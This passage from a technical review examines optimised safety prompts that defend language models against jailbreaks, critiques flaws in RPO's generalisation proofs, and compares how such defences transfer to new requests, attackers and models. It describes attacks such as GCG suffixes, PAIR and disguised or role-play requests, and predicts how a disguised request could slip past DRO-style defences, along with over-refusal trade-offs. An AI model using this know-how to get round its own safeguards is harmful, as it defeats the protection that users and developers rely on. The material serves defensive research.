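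Both searches need a model's weights to compute gradients, but their output is text, so a developer can add it to another model's prompt. Zhou and colleagues optimised a suffix on Llama-2 and tested it on GPT-4. Mo and colleagues describe a version of PAT that sums losses and gradients over several models with the same tokeniser. They used two sizes of Vicuna to make a prefix for OpenAI's models.

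### Searching for readable sentences

Xiong and colleagues wanted a prompt that a person could read. Their Defensive Prompt Patch, or DPP, is usually a suffix, and its score rewards both refusals and help:

$$S = \alpha\, \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request} \oplus \text{patch}) + \beta\, \log P(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{harmless request} \oplus \text{patch})$$

A log-likelihood is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better. The score is the loss from the earlier methods with its sign reversed.

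The update rule is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate prompts and breeds new ones from the best. A developer writes a first version, called the prototype, and GPT-4 rewrites it several times without changing its meaning or length. The program scores all the versions and carries the top 10% forward unchanged. It also scores each word based on the sentences that contain it, and uses these scores when swapping words for synonyms. After five rounds of these swaps, it makes larger changes by exchanging segments between good candidates and occasionally having GPT-4 rewrite one. The program runs 100 steps on one pair of examples, then starts the next pair with the surviving population.

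The harmful examples were 100 AdvBench requests, with refusals generated by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmless ones were 100 questions and answers from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. Xiong and colleagues' notation refers to jailbreak queries, but the dataset they describe contains only plain AdvBench requests without jailbreaks. DPP's search therefore doesn't include an attacker, unlike RPO's and PAT's.

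The weights make a big difference. Xiong and colleagues set *α* = 1 and *β* = 10 for Llama-2, which already refuses readily, and reversed them for Mistral's model because it refuses less. Suppose the search has to choose between two patches, with invented log-likelihoods:

| Invented patch | Refusal | Helpful answer | Score with Llama-2 weights | Score with Mistral weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
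| Stern | −4 | −30 | −4 − 300 = −304 | −40 − 30 = −70 |
| Mild | −12 | −28 | −12 − 280 = −292 | −120 − 28 = −148 |

The stern patch makes the refusal about 3,000 times (*e*⁸) more likely than the mild patch does, but it scores two points lower on the helpful answer. The Llama-2 weights count one point of helpfulness as much as ten points of refusal, so the mild patch scores higher overall despite being eight points behind on refusal. With the Mistral weights, the stern patch scores much higher. The length of the example answers also matters, because the score adds up log-probabilities over every token, and a long helpful answer has more tokens to lose points on than a one-line refusal.

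The real search produced similar patches. The best patch for Llama-2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." The best patch for Mistral was an instruction to begin with "I'm sorry" if the query "relates to defective components". Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training. The search weights probably also explain part of it, since the Mistral search weighted refusal a hundred times more heavily, relative to helpfulness, than the Llama-2 search did.

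These sentences are readable. Xiong and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily, and DPP's patch scored about 57, compared with 8,781 for RPO's suffix. But a developer reading either patch could not tell what it was for, let alone predict where it would fail. The Llama-2 patch doesn't mention safety, and nothing about "defective components" explains why the other patch would block a request for help with a crime. Perhaps repeated synonym swaps gradually replaced words such as "harmful".

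Another of their searches produced a patch closer to what a human might have written. It tells Llama-2 to "stay alert" and avoid harmful or misleading content, which is nearly the same as the self-reminder they used as a baseline.

DPP needs less access to the model than RPO or PAT. Its algorithm uses no gradients, although Xiong and colleagues' comparison table describes it as a gradient-based search. It needs only the model's probabilities for given replies and a second model to rewrite prompts. A developer who can see a model's replies but not its probabilities still couldn't run it.

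### Training vectors instead of words

Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts push both harmful and harmless requests towards refusal. With their method, DRO (Directed Representation Optimization), they tried to train a prompt that pushes the two kinds in opposite directions. DRO works on the model's hidden state just before the reply begins, using a refusal direction they had already fitted there, and doesn't need target replies.

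The method takes a written prompt, such as Meta's default, and replaces its tokens with their vectors, which it can then adjust freely. Let *θ* stand for these vectors, *x*_θ for the hidden state of a request with the adjusted prompt, and *x*_init for its hidden state with the original written one. With *f*ᵣ again giving the log-odds of refusal, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta_r) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_r)\big), \qquad \Delta_r = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_{\text{init}})$$

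The label *l* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a harmful request, the loss is 0.69 if the adjusted prompt makes no difference, 0.05 if it raises the log-odds of refusal by 3, and 3.05 if it lowers them by 3. The last two values swap for a harmless request. Because the loss depends on the change from the original prompt, moving a harmful request further towards refusal reduces the loss even if the model was already sure to refuse it.

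The complete objective has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_h + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_U, \qquad \mathcal{L}_U = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert U^\top (x_\theta - x_{\text{init}}) \rVert^2$$

The harmfulness term ℒₕ has the same form as ℒᵣ, but uses a direction fitted to the labels "harmful" and "harmless" instead of to refusals. It is meant to preserve the model's ability to tell harmful queries from harmless ones. Removing it made little difference, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the refusal term already requires the same ability.

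The last term, the regulariser, limits changes to the parts of the hidden state that the first two terms ignore. Zheng and colleagues measured refusal and harmfulness using only four principal components of a hidden state with *n* dimensions, where *n* is several thousand. Optimising only the first two terms could therefore scramble the remaining *n* − 4 dimensions without penalty. The columns of *U* cover those dimensions, so ℒ_U penalises changes there but not in the four components. Its weight *β* is only 0.001, but the models' ordinary answers became much worse without the term.

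One fixed set of vectors can push two kinds of request in opposite directions because the model processes the prompt and the request together, so the prompt's effect can depend on the request. The model must already represent the two kinds differently, though, since DRO doesn't change the model itself.

Training is quick. Zheng and colleagues reused their 200 "How to" questions and ran 160 steps on two graphics processors. The developer needs the model's weights and hidden states and must be able to input vectors in place of text, so DRO can't protect a model available only through a text interface.

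The trained vectors can't be usefully inspected by converting them to text. When Zheng and colleagues replaced each vector with the nearest real token, 18 of their 24 optimised prompts matched their starting prompts exactly, and the other six differed only slightly. Optimisation had moved the vectors too little to change most of the tokens, but the model behaved quite differently.

A recent method from Google also contrasts harmful and harmless requests, but doesn't need a refusal direction. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, measure how strongly a written safety instruction affects the model's processing of a request. They take the list of numbers entering one of the model's feed-forward layers at the last token of the request, once without the instruction (*A*_clean) and once with it (*A*_safe), and compute

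$$\lambda = \frac{\langle A_{\text{safe}}, A_{\text{clean}} \rangle}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{safe}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}} \rVert}\cos\varphi$$

where *φ* is the angle between the two. If the instruction changes nothing, *λ* is 1. The search tries to make *λ* large for harmful requests and keep it near 1 for harmless ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\lambda^2\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[(1-\lambda^2)^2\big]$$

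With *λ* = 1.2 everywhere, for example, the first term is −1.44 and the second is 0.19*ρ*. The gain from strengthening the instruction is larger than the loss on harmless requests if *ρ* is 1, but smaller if *ρ* is 10. Dherin and colleagues tried 16 values from 0 to 5,000 and found that *ρ* roughly controls the trade-off between fewer successful attacks and fewer false refusals.

If the whole change caused by the instruction is at right angles to *A*_clean, the formula gives *λ* = 1, as if the instruction had no effect. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires the two states to point in nearly the same direction, and say that in practice they do.

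This loss does not refer to refusal. The search strengthens or weakens whatever effect the instruction already has, so the instruction itself must specify the desired behaviour. This also lets the method optimise different parts of the prompt. Dherin and colleagues turned the whole instruction into trainable vectors, and also tried keeping the instruction fixed and adding a suffix of vectors, arbitrary tokens or readable text. All four variants need access to the model's internal states. They ran their main tests on Gemma 3 1B, a very small model by current standards, repeated them on the 4B version, and left direct comparisons with other prompt defences to future work.

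### A new prompt for every request

Each method so far produces one prompt for all requests. In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small network to rewrite the system prompt for each request. The network takes the vectors of the system prompt and the user's message and passes them through two pairs of attention layers. In each pair, the first layer lets the parts of the system prompt influence one another, and the second lets the user's message influence the system prompt. The network outputs the same number of vectors as the original system prompt had, and these go into the unchanged language model together with the message.

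Training adjusts only the small network, using a weighted sum of four losses:

- The refusal loss makes a stock refusal more likely after a harmful request.
- The compliance loss makes a helpful reply more likely after a harmless one. The reply is either a template that begins by agreeing or an answer the model itself wrote earlier.
- The classification loss trains a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's final hidden state.
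- The reconstruction loss keeps the new system prompt close to the original, so that the developer's other instructions survive.

Sharma and colleagues could also add ordinary question-and-answer pairs from Alpaca so that the network learned more than when to refuse. The best settings differed between models, so a developer would have to repeat much of the tuning for each one.

They trained on JailbreakBench, and separately on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests combined with JailbreakBench's harmless ones. Each time, they used 70% of the requests for training and 30% for testing. The first version was trained without any jailbreaks and gave little extra protection against them. Adding examples of six of their 16 attack types to the training set helped a great deal.

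The network learns from errors passed back through the whole language model, and memory limits kept Sharma and colleagues to models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. A prompt that changes with every message also takes more computation to use, because software can't process it once and reuse the result, as it normally can with a fixed system prompt.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, reduced the extra work by moving the prompt inside the model. Their method, DDPO, first finds the layer where the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests differ most. The protected model processes each message up to that layer, and a two-layer network converts the last token's hidden state into a single new vector. The later layers treat this vector as an extra token. DDPO computes the vector once and uses it for the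 entire reply. Obidov and colleagues also considered having a second language model write a prefix for each request, but rejected the idea because two models would have to process every message, and a second model small enough to need little compute might misinterpret it.

The loss is again a weighted sum, with one term for a stock refusal of harmful requests and one for helpful answers to harmless ones. Training updates only the two-layer network, but the developer needs full access to the language model. DDPO is a safety prompt only in a loose sense, since it adds nothing to the model's input and works more like a small classifier that steers the later layers.

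Obidov and colleagues describe DDPO as the first prompt-optimisation defence to generate its vectors dynamically, although Sysformer also does this, at the input instead of in the middle of the model. They criticise PAT, DRO and RPO because a fixed prompt can't adapt to different inputs. This is a little too strong, since a fixed prompt can still affect different requests differently, and DRO depends on that. A network that takes the request as input can vary its output more, but it can also overfit its training examples in more ways.

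### What the training examples have to share with the future

These searches all end before the model is deployed. After that, the prompt, or the network that writes it, has to handle requests that nobody scored. It helps only if those requests resemble the training examples in the right way, and which resemblance matters depends on the design.

| Design | Access needed for the search | What new requests need to share with the examples |
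|---|---|---|
| RPO | Weights and gradients | Attacks no stronger than the worst of the three types |
| PAT | Weights and gradients | Attacks that the prefix can resist after training against one evolving string |
| DPP | Probabilities of given replies | Jailbreaks that leave the request recognisable, since the examples contain none |
| DRO | Weights, hidden states and vector input | Hidden states that fall on the correct side of the same directions |
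| Safety Operator | Weights and internal states | Internal differences between harmful and harmless requests like those in the examples |
| Sysformer | Gradients through the model and vector input | Requests and attack types close to those in the training set |
| DDPO | Gradients and access to a middle layer | Hidden states at the chosen layer that reveal the harm |

The strongest assumption in RPO and PAT is about the attacker. In Zhou and colleagues' theorems, the protection depends on how often a new attacker is stronger than the one used in training. The two methods assume less about topics, but topics are still a limitation, because 25 AdvBench instructions cover only a small part of what people might ask for. DPP's 100 instructions also come from AdvBench. Any protection against very different harmful requests would probably come from the prompt making the model more likely to refuse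 in general.

DRO assumes less about how an attack is worded, but relies more on the model recognising a disguised request as harmful. If someone disguises a harmful request so well that its hidden state looks like that of a harmless one, a written safety prompt would still push it slightly towards refusal. DRO's loss trains the prompt to push harmless-looking requests away from refusal, so the disguised request could be *more* likely to succeed than with the original prompt. The Safety Operator carries a similar risk because it mutes the safety instruction when a request looks harmless. Sysformer and DDPO could also learn to help with anything that resembles their harmless examples. These are predictions from the methods' objectives, not experimental results. They imply that a test using only undisguised harmful requests would show these methods at their best.

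The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. PAT used search queries and DPP used everyday instructions, few of which resemble harmful requests. DRO deliberately used unambiguous harmless questions. A search can't learn to prevent refusals of borderline questions, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, if its examples include nothing like them. Sysformer and the Safety Operator have an advantage because they learned from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones.

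However, these studies mostly test on requests similar to their training data. Sysformer's training and test requests come from the same collections. Dherin and colleagues used a language model to expand JailbreakBench to 300 pairs, then divided them into three groups with matching topics and difficulty to prevent any shift between training and testing. That is a sensible way to check whether *ρ* works as an adjustable control, but it can't show how the method handles requests from other sources.

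## What out-of-domain means and what theory can guarantee

A safety prompt may work well on requests like its examples and badly on others. The generalisation gap measures the difference. For a prompt *p*,

$$G(p) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}}(p) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{build}}(p)$$

Both terms are attack success rates with the prompt in place. The first is the rate on a distribution other than the one the developer used to build the prompt, and the second is the rate on the developer's distribution. A distribution here means the whole population of requests, including how common each kind is. The developer's examples are only a sample from the developer's distribution.

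A large gap doesn't prove that the prompt has stopped working, because the new requests may be harder for the model to refuse even without it. Suppose that without the prompt, attacks succeed on 35% of the old requests and 50% of the new ones, and with it they succeed on 5% and 20%. The gap with the prompt is 15 percentage points, but the prompt lowers the success rate by 30 points on both sets. A gap of zero can also mislead, if the model would have refused all the new requests without the prompt. A useful test therefore also measures both rates without the prompt.

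### What can change

At least five things can differ between the requests a developer used and the ones that arrive later:

- The topic changes when users ask for a kind of harm that the examples didn't include.
- The phrasing changes when users ask for the same harm in other words, another sentence form or another language.
- The disguise changes when attackers wrap the same request in a new jailbreak.
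- The model changes when the developer moves the prompt to a different one.
- The harmless traffic changes when legitimate users start asking for different things. This affects the false refusal rate, which has a generalisation gap of its own.

Any two of these can be hard to tell apart.

| Pair | Hard case |
|---|---|
| Topic and phrasing | A prompt built on questions about how forgers work meets a command to write a forged letter. The topic is the same, but the user now wants a finished document, not an explanation. |
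| Topic and disguise | A user asks for a story in which a character explains a fraud. The story may be a cover, or it may be what the user wants. |
| Topic and model | A newer model can answer a chemistry question that the old one got wrong, so a request that was harmless in practice becomes dangerous. |
| Phrasing and disguise | A request arrives in Hindi. The user may speak Hindi, or may have translated the request to avoid a refusal. |
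| Phrasing and model | The new model splits the same sentence into different tokens, so the same text is a different input. |
| Disguise and model | A gibberish string tuned on one model fails on another. The safety prompt may have stopped it, or it may never have worked there. |
| Harmless traffic and topic | A nurse and a poisoner ask for the lethal dose of the same drug. |
| Harmless traffic and phrasing | Security staff ask how to attack their own network, in the words an intruder would use. |
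| Harmless traffic and disguise | A novelist's role-play looks like a role-play jailbreak. |
| Harmless traffic and model | False refusals rise after a move to a model that refuses more even without the prompt. |

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by changing one thing at a time. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) is a good example of changing only the topic. The researchers fitted a defence on one of five harm categories, using 50 successful jailbreaks and 50 refusals, and tested it on the other four. In a separate experiment, they fitted it on one dataset and tested it on others. They conclude that the defence carries over between categories. But it adjusts the internal states of a vision-language model, so the result doesn't show that a safety prompt would also carry over.

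By contrast, when Zhou and colleagues tested RPO's suffix on HarmBench, four of the six attacks were new, and so were some of the topics, such as copyright infringement. If protection weakens there, either change could be responsible.

Changes in harmless traffic get less attention, but they can break a defence without any attacker. In one example from *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection rejected a harmless request after the researchers inserted a single token associated with attacks, while the original model answered it normally. Optimising a prompt on narrow examples could plausibly produce a similar shortcut.

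### Requests outside an assistant's job

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses "out-of-domain" in a second sense, for requests that fall outside an assistant's assigned job, regardless of its training data. A medical scheduling assistant, for instance, should refuse even a harmless maths question, although a general test such as XSTest would count that refusal as a mistake.

Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 such assistants and tested each with 3,351 off-topic exam questions. They then had a language model rewrite every question to look like part of the assistant's job. The English results for three of the models were:

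| Model | On-topic requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. Qwen-3's score of 77.8 makes it look fairly reliable, even though it answered 71% of the disguised questions.

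Although the questions are harmless, the test isolates the effect of disguise well. An automated check found that the rewriting preserved the content of about 98.6% of the questions, so disguise alone explains most of the drop. The rewriting model had only a broad description of the assistant's policies and didn't revise a question after a refusal, although Lei and colleagues call the disguised questions "adaptive". An attacker who kept revising refused questions would probably do better.

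### RPO's guarantee for new requests

Zhou and colleagues provide the most explicit theory for an optimised safety prompt. They write that optimising RPO's objective is "guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks". The theory gives each answer a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for safer answers, and assumes that the attacker always picks the jailbreak with the lowest reward. The attack success rate is one minus the average reward. A quantity called Diff is the amount by which the suffix lowers that rate. (The printed formulas add the rewards up instead of averaging them, but the proofs only make sense with an average.)

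The RPO paper's Proposition 3.1 is that Diff is at least zero on the training requests against the training attacks. This would be true of a perfect search that could also choose no suffix. RPO's search has to return 20 tokens, tries only a sample of the possible swaps, and scores them by the probability of a particular refusal. The suffix it finds will probably help, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that.

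Lemma 3.2 moves from the *n* training requests, *X*, to the distribution *P* that they came from:

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Diff}(X) - \mathrm{Diff}(P) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

This means the suffix is unlikely to perform much better on the training requests than on new requests of the same kind. The paper introduces the lemma as covering "different datasets", but it only covers new samples from the same distribution, which for RPO means at best more requests like those in AdvBench. The lemma doesn't apply to any of the five changes above.

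The paper doesn't work out how large the margin is. With *n* = 25 and 95% confidence, the formula gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 25}} \approx 0.245$$

or about 24 percentage points. If a suffix cut attack success by 60 points on the 25 requests, a developer could be 95% confident of a cut of at least 35 points on further requests from the same source. Shrinking the margin to 5 points would take about 600 requests.

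This modest guarantee holds only for a suffix chosen before anyone saw the requests. The proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which requires that replacing one of the 25 requests changes the average by at most 1/25. A fixed suffix meets this requirement, but RPO uses the requests to choose the suffix, so replacing one request could change the suffix and therefore all 25 results.

The printed formula avoids this problem by leaving out the suffix. The most sensible reading is that it takes the best possible suffix separately for each request. The lemma is true under that reading, but RPO uses one suffix for all requests.

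The standard repair is to make the margin wide enough to cover every suffix that the search could have returned. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, and the margin becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{20 \ln 32{,}000 + \ln 20}{2 \times 25}} \approx 2.05$$

That is 205 percentage points. No success rate can change by more than 100, so the bound rules nothing out. It is also very pessimistic, because the search measured only about 500 × 64 = 32,000 candidates (the match with the vocabulary size is a coincidence). Even if someone had fixed those candidates in advance, the margin would be 52 points. That figure is too optimistic, because the training requests helped determine which candidates came up.

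Newer theory suggests that this isn't just a weakness of the calculation. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that holds for all text prompts up to a given length. With RPO's numbers, it gives a margin of about 840 points. The paper also proves that large gaps are possible even with short prompts. With 25 examples and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there is some model and some distribution for which, with at least 90% probability, an 11-token prompt exists whose results on the examples differ from its true performance by at least 90 points.

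That proof uses an artificial model built to memorise, and nothing suggests that Llama-2 behaves like it. But the result does rule out any useful guarantee based only on RPO's prompt length and number of examples. A guarantee would also have to use some fact about the model or the search, such as the model's existing tendency to refuse. An empty bound isn't evidence that RPO's suffix transfers well or badly, so that question has to be tested by experiment.

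### RPO's guarantee for new attackers

The rest of the theory concerns an attacker whom the developer didn't train against. Zhou and colleagues call the training attacker *τ* and the new one *ζ*. Their definition of how much the suffix helps against *ζ* compares the model with the suffix under *τ*'s attacks to the model without it under *ζ*'s attacks. To measure how much the suffix helps, one would use *ζ*'s attacks in both cases.

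A single request with invented rewards shows the problem:

| | Without suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training attacker *τ* | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| New attacker *ζ* | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The suffix does nothing against the new attacker, so the true improvement is zero. But the paper's definition gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, much better than the 0.3 the suffix achieves against the attacker it was trained on. The stronger the new attacker is against the undefended model, the better the suffix appears.

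According to Proposition 3.3, this quantity is at least Diff against the training attacker plus the share of requests on which the new attacker is stronger. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, but the quantity is 0.8 and can never exceed 1. The mistake is in the last line of the proof, which replaces the difference between the undefended rewards, 0.5 here, with 1 whenever it is positive. The step also fails when the new attacker is weaker, because it replaces a negative difference with zero.

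Theorem 3.4 combines the proposition with the lemma. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\mathrm{Diff}(P, \zeta) \ge \mathrm{Diff}(X, \tau) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}} + n\,p_{\zeta,\tau}$$

where *p* with its subscripts is the probability that the new attacker is stronger on a given request. The accompanying text explains that protection "may degrade more significantly" when this probability is high. But the last term has a plus sign, so the guaranteed protection *rises* with it. With 25 requests, a probability of just 10% adds 2.5 to a quantity that can't be more than 1. The factor of *n* looks like a slip, because the proposition averages over requests and the average of the indicator is just the probability. Removing it would still leave the sign wrong.

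A weaker claim does survive. Let *q* be the share of requests on which the new attacker gets a worse answer than the training attacker *from the defended model*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\zeta}(p) \le \mathrm{ASR}_{\tau}(p) + q$$

for any fixed suffix *p*. This supports the sensible idea behind RPO, which is that training against stronger attacks should leave fewer attacks that do better. But *q* has to describe attacks on the defended model, and the paper's theorem compares the attackers without the suffix. An attack that looks weak on the undefended model might exploit a flaw in the suffix. A developer also can't measure *q* without running the new attack against the defended model, and that would reveal the success rate directly.

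### Limits on any safety prompt

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Text that resembles the ill-behaved part makes the model more likely to behave like it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough input can overcome a fixed aligning prompt, and that the length needed grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. From measurements on Llama 2 13B, they estimate a ratio of about 1.5, so each sentence added to the prompt would add about one and a half sentences to the input that is sure to work. This is an upper limit on the length needed, so a shorter attack might also succeed.

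The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part never disappears completely and that the two parts stay distinguishable throughout. It also assumes that the aligning prompt is typical text from the well-behaved part, which is reasonable for Meta's default prompt but not for RPO's gibberish. The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness, not harmful requests, and an aligning prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

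Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that no method of rewriting inputs can simultaneously treat similar inputs similarly, leave safe inputs unchanged, and make every output safe. The main theorem does not apply to safety prompts, because they add text to safe inputs too. A relaxed version comes closer to applying. If the defence changes the risk score of safe inputs by at most *ε*, some input exactly at the danger threshold will still score at least the threshold minus *ε*. With a threshold of 0.5 and an *ε* of 0.02, that input would score at least 0.48.

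This shows that a prompt which hardly affects safe requests can't move every borderline request far from the threshold, a trade-off similar to the one the readiness hypothesis predicts. A score of 0.48 still counts as safe, so the result doesn't prove that a safety prompt must fail. The theorem also assumes that inputs form a continuous space, which text doesn't, although Bhatt and colleagues argue that one can always fit a continuous surface to a finite set of observations.

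*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues by counting that the guardrails that can fit in a model's context window are far fewer than the potentially adversarial prompts. We can't tell from this count alone how often a defence fails, because one general instruction can cover a huge number of requests.

### What a sound guarantee would need

Some guarantees avoid the flaws in RPO's theory, but they are narrower. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) starts with a fixed list of prompts, tests them on a sample from the deployment distribution, and keeps those whose risk is, with high confidence, below a chosen limit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to prompts found by a search. These prompts instruct a separate model to block or allow each message, and the guarantee limits the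 share of attacks that this model misses.

The simpler method searches for a prompt on one set of examples and calculates the guarantee on another. The guarantee weakens as the number of prompts under consideration grows. If a single fixed prompt misses none of 25 fresh attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 11.3% of attacks from the same distribution. If the developer picked it from 20 candidates, the limit rises to 21.3%.

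This method couldn't certify any prompt in four of twelve prompt-injection settings. A second method certified a prompt in all twelve. It let the search use the certification set, but only through a few restricted answers, so that the search couldn't tailor prompts to that set. In every certified setting, the miss rate on a final test set stayed within the chosen limit. Stricter limits made the guard block more harmless messages. With GPT-5.4-mini on one dataset, the guard let through 89% of harmless messages when the miss-rate limit was 30%, and 78% when it was 10%.

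A developer can also get a guarantee without holding back examples. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use the same data for training and certification, and add a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the training produced. They tested this on small changes to a model's weights, but the mathematics also covers prompts. Readable prompts would get a smaller penalty if the developer measured description length with a language model chosen in advance. For 20-token prompts with the perplexities of DPP's readable patch and RPO's suffix (57 and 8,781), a simple bound of this kind gives margins of about 32 and 48 percentage points with 400 training requests. Both margins are wide, but the difference is a reason to prefer readable prompts.

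These basic guarantees assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test sample. Zollo and colleagues extend some of theirs to changed distributions, but any such extension needs some link between the old and new requests. If 90% of future requests follow the old distribution and 10% concern a new topic, the generalisation gap of a fixed prompt can't exceed 10 points, however badly the prompt handles that topic. If every request concerns a new topic, the limit is 100 points, and only an assumption about how the model treats new topics can lower it.

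Small changes to the system can also void a guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a model that answers only when its confidence is high enough, with an error limit of 10%. The error rate rose to 20.3% when the researchers switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating on new examples lowered it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Lamb and colleagues likewise require a new certificate after any change to the monitored model's weights, its system prompt or the distribution of requests.

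An attacker who reacts to the defence deliberately changes the distribution of requests. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover such attackers. They separately tested an attacker who could try up to 100 variants of each attack, and the prompt certified at the 10% limit missed no more than 7%. That is encouraging, but it is an experimental result for one kind of attack on one dataset, and the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

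## How well safety prompts transfer to new harmful queries

Existing guarantees mostly don't cover harmful requests from a new source, so researchers have to test whether a safety prompt transfers. Five of the optimisation methods come with relevant experiments.

| Method | Optimised on | Tested on | Models tested | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 200 "How to" questions | MaliciousInstruct, first 100 requests in AdvBench | Eight chat models of about 7B | LlamaGuard |
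| RPO | 25 AdvBench requests, three attacks | JailbreakBench (100 requests), HarmBench (400) | Vicuna, Llama-2, Qwen-1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | LlamaGuard on JailbreakBench, HarmBench's own classifier on HarmBench |
| PAT | 25 AdvBench requests, one evolving attack string | AdvBench | Vicuna, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | A measure adapted from the GCG paper and a later defence paper |
| DPP | 100 AdvBench requests | AdvBench, JailbreakBench | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B 0.2 | A list of refusal phrases |
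| Sysformer | 70% of JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT | The other 30% | Five models of up to 8B | GPT-4o-mini, LlamaGuard |

The newest of these models came out in 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the rates are poor estimates for current products. They still help show under which kinds of change a prompt keeps working.

### New topics and phrasing

Zheng and colleagues trained DRO on questions beginning "How to" and tested it on two sets with different wording. MaliciousInstruct has 100 questions such as "Ways to...?" and "Ideas for...?", covering ten kinds of harm, including sabotage, theft and defamation. AdvBench consists of commands.

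They compared DRO with Meta's written prompt and with ordinary prompt tuning. The tuning started from the same written prompt and used the same 200 questions, but it trained the vectors only to reproduce example replies. Average compliance across the eight models was:

| Test | No prompt | Written prompt | Ordinary tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
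| AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| AdvBench with GCG strings | 54.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |

DRO did best in every row, but the written prompt, which involved no search, had already removed most of the compliance with harmful requests. On plain AdvBench requests, the written prompt cut compliance by 39 percentage points, and DRO cut it by another 9.

Most of that further gain came from one model. Version 0.1 of Mistral's model complied with 62% of AdvBench requests under the written prompt and 6% under DRO. Across the other seven models, average compliance fell only from 2.9% to 0.7%, because they had little room to improve.

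With that Mistral model excluded, ordinary tuning raised average compliance with harmful AdvBench queries from 2.9% to 4.0%. Five of the eight models complied more often under the tuned prompt than under the written prompt it started from.

The tuned prompt did the most damage in the test with attack strings. Zheng and colleagues took strings that GCG had produced against Llama-2 and added them to the requests for every model. Llama-2 complied with 2% of these requests without a safety prompt, none under the written prompt or DRO, and 27% under the tuned prompt. CodeLlama, which also had extensive safety training, complied with 7% without a prompt and 13% with the tuned one. A developer who tested a tuned prompt only on more "How to" questions could deploy one that leaves the model more vulnerable to these attacks than having no prompt.

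Since the two methods shared their training questions and starting text, the difference probably comes from what each method trained the vectors to do. DRO's refusal term seems to be responsible for the transfer. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, compliance on AdvBench was 10.0%, about the same as with the written prompt. When they removed the regulariser instead, compliance was 1.0%.

Replacing DRO's 100 harmful training questions with AdvBench requests left compliance on MaliciousInstruct unchanged at 1.6%. The exact topics and phrasing of the examples therefore seem to matter little for DRO. The readiness hypothesis predicts this, since a general push towards refusal shouldn't depend much on the topic. However, both test sets changed topic and phrasing together. Both also consist of plainly worded harmful requests, so they can't show what happens when a model doesn't recognise the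 harm.

### The same attack on a new benchmark

Zhou and colleagues optimised one RPO suffix on Llama-2 and tested it on two benchmarks. The results for PAIR, the attack in which another language model writes and revises the prompts, were very different:

| Model | JailbreakBench, no defence | JailbreakBench, RPO | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% | 16% | 50.3% | 32.5% |
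| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 6% | 36.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 6% | 33.8% | 31.2% |

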